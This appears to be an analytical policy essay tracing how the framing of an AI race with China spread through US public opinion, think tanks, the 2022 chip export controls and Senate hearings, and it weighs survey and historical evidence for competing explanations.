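As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance, cyber operations and other systems. A control group read nothing more. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of three additional messages, whose wording appears in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

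- **Nationalism.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks.** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI they do not understand or cannot control, causing a catastrophic accident. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
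- **Common humanity.** This message contains the same warning about a catastrophic accident, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers can also create it for the good of the world.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

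| Message | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Agree: cooperate | Disagree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment. Support was slightly lower among those who read it than in the control group, but each group had only about 500 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Support for cooperation was also lower, by a similarly small amount.

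Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect. The share of people who agreed with military investment fell by about three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. GovAI reports a 27 percent reduction in agreement, but this appears to be the relative fall in the average score. If strong agreement counts as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. The message did not clearly increase support for cooperation.

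Even this effect is hard to interpret, because the common humanity message contained the same paragraph about a catastrophic accident and changed almost nothing. The quotations may explain the difference. Musk blamed competition between states, while Hawking described AI as dangerous without saying that competition made it so, and ended on a hopeful note. Participants may also have trusted one man more than the other on this subject. The effect could also be due to chance, since the study compared three messages on two questions, and more comparisons make a chance difference more likely.

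Another limitation is that the control group had already read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only whether a nationalist call to win added anything once people believed the race was under way. Measuring the effect of the race framing itself would have required a group that read about AI without any mention of China.

Many participants may also have already believed that China was strong in AI. In a separate part of the survey, about 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States gave American research the same ratings. GovAI contrasted this with an estimate by the researcher Jeffrey Ding that China had about half of America's AI capability. The public may have picked up an exaggerated view of China's abilities from the news, but the survey did not examine where people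 got their impressions.

Most people did not see more military AI and cooperation with China as alternatives. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the answers to the two statements, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China. Winning support for one policy may therefore not change opinion on the other.

### Does fear of AI reduce support for military AI?

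More recent evidence complicates the result of the war-risks message. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, from systems that advise on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control. One of the predictions the researchers registered in advance was that people who saw greater risks in AI would be less willing to let armies use it.

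People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it. Support was also higher among people with hawkish views on foreign policy and, in Europe, among those who distrusted Russia. The strongest predictor of support, however, was a belief that AI is beneficial.

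The survey did not test any messages, so it cannot show that warning people about AI would make them want more of it in the army. People who have thought a lot about AI may rate its benefits, risks and military value all highly. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which could produce the same pattern. But the result undermines the assumption that a frightened public will favour restraint. The clearest resistance was to fully autonomous lethal force, which had the least support in every country.

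### Warnings of cyber doom

Frightening forecasts have a longer history in cyber security, where officials and commentators have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes such scenarios as a key tactic for drawing attention to future threats, and argues that they are unrealistic and express an older Western fear of technology running out of control.

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, gives some reason to expect that stressing a foreign threat works. *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (PsyPost, 2015) reports on a review of more than 50 years of studies, which found that such messages appear to influence attitudes and behaviour. Much of this research concerns health, where a frightened smoker can respond by quitting.

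According to a common model of fear appeals, people act to reduce a danger when they believe that it is severe, that it could affect them, that the proposed response would work, and that they are able to carry it out. Those who believe only the first two may instead try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that nothing can be done. The evidence for the role of the last two beliefs is less settled. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) points out that earlier studies had not properly separated the effect of telling people that a response works from the effect of telling them that they can carry it out.

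In October 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyber attack that cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. It depicts looting, deaths and a president who cannot stop society from breaking down, but offers almost no advice on preventing such an attack. Researchers collected 16,501 tweets about the programme and classified 1,649 of them. In about 36 percent, the writer expressed a feeling that such an attack could happen to them, and in 26 percent, that it would be severe. Only 20 percent mentioned any response to the danger, and none mentioned any way for individuals to prevent an attack. About one in six expressed fatalism or a wish not to think about it. Tweets that mentioned the danger were more likely to be fatalistic.

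The researchers concluded that doom scenarios without a workable response can be counterproductive. Their evidence fits that view but cannot establish it, because they did not randomly assign viewers to the programme or test a version that included a remedy. Seventy percent of the tweets were reposts or slightly altered copies, so there were far fewer independent reactions than tweets. The categories also overlapped. A viewer's joke that she would not survive expressed both severe danger and helplessness, so the two would appear related even if the programme had changed nobody's opinion.

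People may still disagree about the danger after a real attack. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyber attack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted the attack to fit what they already believed. An incident may therefore strengthen the convictions of officials who were already worried without persuading the sceptics.

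Warnings about a foreign threat can also help the adversary. After the British minister Pat McFadden warned about Russian cyber attacks in 2024, Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argued that such rhetoric helps Russia, whose information campaigns try to make Western countries look vulnerable and to erode trust in their infrastructure. This effect is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and does not measure it.

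Threat appeals may work better on officials than on television viewers because officials have more power to act. A frightening scenario about the power grid that leaves the public fatalistic may still persuade legislators if it comes with a bill they can pass.

### Why threats worked on China and often failed on climate

American politicians of both parties have long used fear to win support for policy. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025) compares warnings about China and climate change to show the rewards and risks of this approach. The warnings about China helped to mobilise Washington, while those about the climate often failed to. Both described large dangers, so the size of the alleged danger cannot explain the difference.

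Three other differences between China and climate change might matter. China is a rival whose leaders make decisions, whereas much of the blame for climate change falls on ordinary activities such as driving and heating homes. The US government already had tools to use against China, including tariffs, military spending and export controls, while cutting emissions requires changes throughout the economy and depends partly on other countries. And people can imagine a war over Taiwan within a few years, but many of the worst effects of a warmer climate are decades away.

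All three of these differences point in the same direction, so two cases cannot show which of them mattered. Other cases help a little. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the "millennium bug", a fault that many people feared would disable computers on 1 January 2000, although no enemy was behind it. The problem had a fixed date, and engineers knew how to repair the software. This suggests that an enemy is not essential to get governments to act, at least when the remedy is technical and few people object to it.

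The proposed remedy also has to suit the audience. In an American experiment on climate advertisements, a message that people could solve the problem by working together reduced support for climate policy among right-leaning participants. They may have rejected the solution and then discounted the problem. Stressing the Chinese threat could therefore have an important advantage in Washington, since it gives policymakers a reason for both military spending that many Republicans like and industrial subsidies that many Democrats like.

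The comparison with climate also depends on what counts as success. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, which relied on subsidies. Supporters defended it partly as a way to compete with Chinese manufacturers. Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025, so the argument about China may have helped to win votes without creating lasting agreement about the climate. Fear also spreads climate messages more easily than it produces action. In a test on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, described by the environmental website Resilience, a "doom and gloom" message was highly effective at getting people to share information about climate change, but sharing takes much less commitment than supporting a costly law.

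### Warnings of AI catastrophe

As in the climate case, warnings that humans could lose control of AI don't involve a foreign enemy. The companies building the dangerous systems are often American, and many officials regard them as national assets. Warnings about a crisis with China or about terrorists using AI do involve an enemy. If naming an enemy helps persuade officials, warnings about misuse should persuade them more easily than warnings about loss of control, even if they consider both equally likely.

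The lack of a ready remedy may be a larger obstacle. A government that fears losing the race can fund laboratories or restrict chips on its own. If it fears losing control of AI, it can require safety tests at home, but halting dangerous research would require China to stop too. In 2018, GovAI asked Americans how likely the United States and China were to be able to cooperate on five AI problems. Average answers ranged from 40 percent for preventing abusive surveillance to 48 percent for keeping AI safe and aligned with human values. People with those expectations might accept the warning about losing control but doubt that both countries would stop.

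The time horizon is a less convincing explanation, at least for the public. In the 2018 survey, 39 percent of respondents saw at least a 60 percent chance that, within ten years, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. Respondents were also told that some people feared failures of critical AI systems could kill a tenth of humanity. On average, they put the chance that such failures would affect large numbers of Americans within a decade at 55 percent. Yet they rated these failures as slightly less important to manage than any of the 12 other AI problems in the survey, including data privacy and bias in hiring. Many evidently did not regard the danger as remote but still did not give it priority. Some may have given a middling answer because they had never considered the question.

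For someone who wants restraint, even a warning that meets all three conditions may produce the wrong policy. A general who hears that superintelligence could overpower any opponent has a reason to want it first. Perceived risk and support for military AI were positively linked in nine countries, which is consistent with that reaction. The war-risks message in the 2018 experiment had the opposite effect, but it presented racing as the cause of the disaster, so building faster was no longer an obvious way to be safe.

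The contrast with the Hawking message suggests that advocates of restraint should explain how competition creates the danger, but the only evidence is a single small effect that may not last. GovAI proposed testing more substantial messages, such as opinion articles and videos, that explain how American investment in military AI would make cooperation with China less likely.

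## How did the race view take hold in Washington?

Senator Ted Cruz described AI as a contest with China in November 2016, two years before GovAI tested such messages on the public. He was chairing Congress's first hearing devoted solely to AI. Most of his opening statement, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, praised what AI could do for medicine, transport and economic growth. Towards the end he warned that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have implications for national security. He cited a newspaper report that Chinese internet companies meant to compete head-to-head with American ones in AI.

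One of the five witnesses was Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The company, which would later emphasize the Chinese threat, was therefore represented from the start, but Cruz gave his warning before Brockman spoke. According to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016), the witnesses wanted the country to train more experts and spend more on the field. A senator could support these mild proposals without believing in superintelligence or thinking badly of China.

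Warnings multiplied after July 2017, when China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race back to that plan. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compared the moment with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In January 2018 a House subcommittee held a hearing on *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies*. In his testimony, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, William Carter of CSIS listed AI alongside anti-satellite weapons, electronic warfare and quantum computing as areas where China had made significant progress.

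Washington's view of China was hardening for other reasons too. In 2019 Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who both later worked for President Biden, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the period of engagement with China was over. An interviewer raised that judgement with Sullivan in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Sullivan had therefore accepted the premise of rivalry before he became Biden's national security adviser.

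### The National Security Commission on AI

In March 2018, Elise Stefanik, the Republican who chaired that year's hearing, introduced a bill for a national commission on AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defence act, which Trump signed in August, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018). Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

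The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and his vice chair Robert Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", which they described as America's peer in many areas of AI. They were open about trying to persuade, saying that they had a duty to "convince the leaders in the U.S. government". Their main proposals were:

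- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House
- a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve to supply the government with technologists
- about $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing
- $40 billion for AI research
- armed forces and intelligence agencies that would be "AI-ready" by 2025

The full report also recommended tighter export controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips. The commission had been pressing for stronger controls since at least mid-2020 (Samp and Chambliss, 2020). But the report also raised the concern that military AI could make conflicts escalate, which Klare (2021) highlighted in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

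Many of the smaller proposals became law. Congress put 19 recommendations into the defence act for 2021, a former spokesperson for the commission told The Batch in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). They included tests of recruits' computational thinking and money for non-military AI research. The act passed before the commission's final report appeared, so these recommendations came from its interim reports. For the following year's bill, Stefanik and the Democrat Jim Langevin secured nearly a dozen amendments in committee, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The final act also required the Pentagon to report on what it was doing about the commission's advice. The Batch repeats a figure of more than 190 laws for 2021, but Congress passed fewer than 100 that year, so the figure must count something else, perhaps individual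 provisions.

Congress adopted only some of the larger proposals. It did not create the council, though Sullivan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he set up a new directorate for technology and national security inside the National Security Council. Congress did provide $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing in August 2022. By then a chip shortage had shut down car factories, which gave members a reason to vote for the subsidies whatever they thought about AI.

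The commission supplied text that Congress enacted, but it is less clear how many members it convinced. A defence act contains hundreds of provisions and almost always passes, so a clause on recruits' aptitude tests needs the support of only a few committee members and their staff. Stefanik and Langevin, who had led the 2018 hearing together, were allies of the commission, and most of their colleagues never had to form a view.

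### From think tanks into office

Export controls on chips did not need a new law, so their advocates only had to convince the executive branch, which several of them joined.

CSET, the Georgetown centre, began work in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, also sat on the NSCAI. The fullest accounts of what followed are WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* and The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both based on interviews with former officials.

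Three CSET scholars published proposals on China's access to computing power in 2020. In February, Tarun Chhabra and a co-author urged the United States and its allies to coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April, Saif Khan and a co-author recommended controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China reliant on democracies for the best chips. In August, Ben Buchanan called computing power a key ingredient of AI and warned that America was running out of time to restrict China's access to it.

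All three went to work on AI policy in the Biden White House, as did Matheny. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI, joined the administration too. A former official told WIRED that work on the equipment controls began as early as the presidential transition.

The plan soon went beyond Khan's paper. Controlling equipment would stop China from making its own advanced chips, but Chinese laboratories could still buy them from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. In 2021 some officials decided that keeping China dependent was no longer enough, and that Washington should cut off the chips themselves. They could do so under the "foreign direct product rule," which the first Trump administration had used against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. The rule allowed Washington to block sales of goods made abroad if American technology had helped to make them.

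By the end of 2021, the China plan was so far along that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States would not do the same to Russia, two people told The Wire China. Biden approved the controls by early 2022. He asked for them to be narrow, using words such as "scalpel", but four people recalled that his general instruction on economic and technological competition was to "go for the jugular". The administration then spent months trying to recruit Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines.

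In August 2022 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited the island. A former official said that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made them more urgent, but that they were not a direct response to it. Sullivan announced the new aim on 16 September. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The controls came out on 7 October, about eight weeks before ChatGPT.

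The administration publicly justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance technology to abuse human rights. The former officials WIRED interviewed had differing private motives. Some explicitly had AGI in mind, and believed that an AI able to improve itself could leave rivals hopelessly behind. Others worried about automated hacking or new biological weapons. Still others pointed to reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Any of these beliefs was enough to support the rule, so its adoption is poor evidence that a particular one persuaded policymakers.

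### Who had to be persuaded

Chhabra and his colleagues held their beliefs before they took office, so their appointment changed who made the policy without anyone having to change their mind. If anyone was persuaded, it would have been the people whose agreement they needed.

Chhabra and Matheny described the plan over breakfast to Alan Estevez, who became the Commerce Department's top export control official in the spring of 2022 and would issue the rules. Estevez had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon and already thought that military planners would rather face an adversary with worse technology, whether or not AI was about to take off, so the briefing gave him a plan that suited his convictions. He said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how to proceed, though not about the direction.

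His superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, seems never to have fully accepted the plan's ambition. In 2023 her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as good as one the administration was about to ban, and the White House and three other agencies overruled it. In December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Yet she pressed the allies hard to match the controls.

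Estevez believed he had persuaded the Dutch and the Japanese. He said the sales pitch was that AI is the future, "and they bought that". Both allies agreed to parallel controls in January 2023, three months after Washington had acted alone. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep military AI from China, but that its government would also rather lose sales than come into conflict with the United States. Because the allies were under pressure when they heard the argument about AI, Estevez may have given the argument too much credit.

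### A planning exercise and two essays

In 2022 Sullivan also gathered officials from across the government to work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, including trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The results are classified. Sullivan told The Verge, in *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, that the scenarios assumed export controls would continue, so officials did not use the exercise to decide whether to have them. The exercise does show that senior people were paying attention to the race before ChatGPT. It may also have entrenched the idea of a race, since participants planned for how one might unfold and not for the possibility that there was none.

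According to Transformer, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, and three ideas spread through policy circles: that AGI was near, that progress would then be sudden, and that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Two widely read essays developed these ideas into arguments in 2024.

In "Situational Awareness", published in June, Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth in computing power and the improvement of algorithms to argue that AGI was plausible by 2027. He then made the usual AGI-race argument that automated research would lead to superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise this and either steal the technology or try to outbuild America. He recommended much stricter security at the laboratories, a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply, and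 eventually a government project. He later founded an investment fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that bets on energy, chips and data centres. The fund gave him a financial interest in the build-out he had recommended, though he could have started it because he believed his forecast.

In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", crediting the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government. A coalition of democracies would expand its AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. It would then use its lead to make authoritarian governments choose between facing a superior military and accepting democratic reform in return for a share of AI's economic benefits. Amodei thus added an account of how winning might end the race to Aschenbrenner's argument, which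 was mostly about why it must be won.

Both essays appeared after the October 2022 controls, so neither can have caused them. They could have influenced later advice, such as the U.S.-China commission's November 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program." But the timing is equally consistent with the commissioners and the essayists drawing on ideas already in circulation.

By the end of Biden's term, the race had become the main theme of private briefings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), his team told reporters that they calculated every move to keep China from getting to AI first. Sullivan nevertheless advised Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping. He later described his approach as "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's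 AI Policy approach*.

### Three explanations

People who have studied this history disagree about what drove it. Their explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When the race view should gain ground | Policies it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promoted it | When firms face regulation or want contracts | Light rules and military purchases |
| A small expert network carried it into office | When members of the network take up their posts | Measures they had already proposed |
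| Officials responded to events | After Chinese moves or advances in AI | Measures aimed at those developments |

The Transformer article offers versions of the first two. It draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised the race narrative for years, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a warning that he and Stephen Cave published in 2018. Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses that the site's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports the author's employer. The same foundation paid for CSET and funded RAND, so the article criticises a network that its backer helped to build. Funding from a foundation worried about AI catastrophe might favour the case against racing, but it gave the author no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's part in the story.

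### The case that companies sold the race

The best evidence for the first explanation is that executives often invoked China when they wanted government money or opposed regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited in the article, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned senators that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, pressed for more military spending on AI, and its chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring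 safety tests for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

These cases document lobbying, and in some of them the lobbying plainly did not persuade. One official who dealt with Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, comes closer to showing influence. It finds that industry witnesses linked unfettered development to American values, and that a number of senators then made the same connection. That order suggests influence, but Cruz had been making a similar argument since 2016, and a senator may repeat a witness's words because she already agrees with them.

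The October 2022 controls are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. They cost some of America's most valuable companies sales in China, which provided 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year. The three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a prominent lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies, but the Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024. In January 2025 it added worldwide limits on AI chip sales, a policy inspired by the race. An Nvidia vice president used the language of the race to oppose the limits, accusing the administration of undermining "America's leadership".

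Companies had different interests, however. Anthropic wanted tight controls and Nvidia wanted none, and both argued that their preference would help America win. Corporate promotion therefore explains the spread of race language and its use against domestic regulation much better than it explains the Biden administration's most important decision.

### The case that a network carried it in

The second explanation fits that decision well. The controls came after the people who had proposed them joined the government, and the rule resembled their papers. Several former officials credited Chhabra's determination and skill in bringing the departments together. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through such policies. Outsiders are unlikely to find much stronger evidence that particular people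 changed a national security decision about AI.

The role of funding is less clear. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer writes only that these funders and institutes "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking. That caution is justified, because a grant shows only that a foundation wanted research on a subject, and a fellowship shows only that someone had access. RAND's part in the 2022 decision is particularly doubtful, since Matheny became its president only that year, after working in the White House.

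The network did not create the wider contest. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and worked with the Dutch to keep their most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says that administration fired the first shot with its actions against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. Biden and Sullivan themselves also wanted a tough policy on Chinese technology. Without the CSET group, they would probably have adopted some further controls, but perhaps not a near-total ban on selling China the best AI chips, and perhaps not so soon.

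The network also does not explain Congress's enthusiasm. In 2023 the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul, published a review that faulted the Commerce Department for often putting companies' interests before national security. Republicans did not need a group of Biden appointees to convince them that the administration should be harder on China.

### The case that the race is real

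Officials usually give the third explanation, that they reacted to what China did and to what AI could do. The best evidence for it is that China's drive for technological independence began before the American restrictions, though the restrictions may have strengthened it. FDD (2025), a think tank that supports the restrictions, points out that Beijing has put billions of dollars into its chip industry through a national fund since 2014 and has included self-sufficiency in its plans since 2015.

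The timing fits this explanation better for the later controls than for the first ones. The 2023 rules banned a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit just inside the old limits, and further rules followed the news in October 2024 that a Taiwanese manufacturer might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. In 2022 no single event triggered the policy. China's missile exercises came after Biden had approved it, and ChatGPT came out after it was published. Specialists had been watching language models improve since at least 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, but the president heard about that progress through them. For the first controls, then, the second and third explanations describe parts of the same process.

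Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, gives the fullest answer to the claim that the race is an invention, relying on China's own leaders. In June 2024 Xi told scientists to fight on "the front line and main battlefield of international competition", and the Party then built its economic programme around emerging technologies, above all AI. Cities such as Hefei set up investment funds to support them, and even a state-owned liquor company started funds for chips and biotechnology. On this evidence, China's leaders also think they are competing.

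Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a narrower claim. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that Americans have "almost entirely constructed" the narrative that China is racing to artificial superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance. Williams does not really defend that narrative. He mentions rivalry over AGI between American and Chinese laboratories, but he expects AI to become a general-purpose technology like electricity, and most of his evidence concerns industry, robotics and self-reliance. Both men could be right, because China can compete hard to build and use AI without racing to superintelligence. The Chinese conduct Williams describes gives American officials a reason to fund research and protect military technology, but it does not by itself explain why some of them came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

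Xi's 2024 speech is also weak evidence of what American officials were responding to, since he gave it 20 months after the October 2022 chip controls. In it, he complained that foreigners controlled key technologies. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold, but by the time of the speech Chinese leaders also had the controls to react to.

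## What has the race argument achieved in Congress and the White House?

Members of Congress were already describing AI as a contest with China before the October 2022 chip controls, but they talked about other aspects of AI more often. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff, one of the two Purdue researchers behind the email experiment on state legislators, collected 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019. He searched these, along with about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, for words linked to ethics, innovation or competition between countries. A single message could count towards more than one frame.

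| Share of messages about AI, 2017–2019 | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| Public | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| *New York Times* | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high partly because a long article is more likely than a tweet to contain one of the words. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned competition grew from almost zero to about a quarter, while the share that mentioned ethics grew from almost zero to about half.

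Schiff also tested whether Congress was following the public. He compared weekly counts using models that account for drift in each series and its dependence on its own recent values. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. The link was almost as strong for tweets about innovation. For tweets about competition, the difference was 0.03 on an average of 0.8, too small to distinguish from zero, and coverage in the *New York Times* made no detectable difference either. A second model, which looked for delayed effects, produced a similar pattern.

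Schiff suggests that on geopolitical and military questions policymakers may listen only to experts. That would fit the history of the chip controls, which a small network of specialists designed. But the data had fewer than one competition tweet a week, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical voters.

Schiff's counts stop in 2019. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers the period after ChatGPT, using a close reading of testimony at six Senate hearings instead of counting frames. It argues that senators took their talk of American values from industry witnesses, but it is not always clear who spoke first. For example, the study cites Senator Chris Coons's concern that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Coons expressed this concern at the first hearing, while the Nvidia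 and DeepMedia executives whom the study quotes on the same theme testified at later ones. He may have been responding to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had already said at the first hearing that American leadership was critical, or he may have held the concern before the hearing.

By January 2026 the phrase was so common that a Republican congressman, Blake Moore, worried about its overuse. "We just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" he asked, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

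### Altman's two hearings

Technology companies were using China as a defence against regulation before most members of Congress had said much about AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. Congress did not break up Facebook, but the argument did not protect the company from the executive branch. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Federal Trade Commission sued to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, a case the company eventually won.

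Altman took a different approach in May 2023, when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired professor known for challenging the AI industry's claims. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Altman proposing licences and safety tests for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, while Marcus wanted a cabinet-level body and an international agency.

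The senators were receptive. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. Durbin also asked what an American agency could do about AI built abroad. Altman replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent, and that American power over the supply of chips could help Washington set standards other countries would join. Seven months earlier, the Biden administration had used that power to hold China back.

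Congress did not create the agency. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign of sweeping new rules on the day of the hearing. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its selective tracker of AI bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

When Altman next testified, in May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and Ted Cruz chaired its Commerce Committee. Cruz titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race" and invited four executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In his opening statement, Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that it should regulate AI lightly, as it did the internet in the 1990s, rather than follow Europe's approach.

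Altman agreed, saying it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release and asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Goldman reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (2025) that he faced largely "friendly and deferential lawmakers".

The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, accepted the race argument but drew different conclusions from it. She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for AI, more public money for research, and a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would tell the world which suppliers to trust. She asked the four executives, who all wanted America to win, whether the institute should set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said it could be helpful but was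 not needed.

The two hearings are weak evidence that the race argument had won over the Senate, because the second was held by a different committee under a different party, and its chairman had held his view since 2016. Altman, however, had clearly changed his public position. By 2025 OpenAI was part of Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres, and needed permits, electricity and investors. His new argument suited those needs, although he may also have come to believe it.

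Soon after the hearing, the administration withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip sales. Altman and his colleagues can't take much credit, because Cruz had said in his opening statement that Trump already planned to withdraw them.

### Hearings about China

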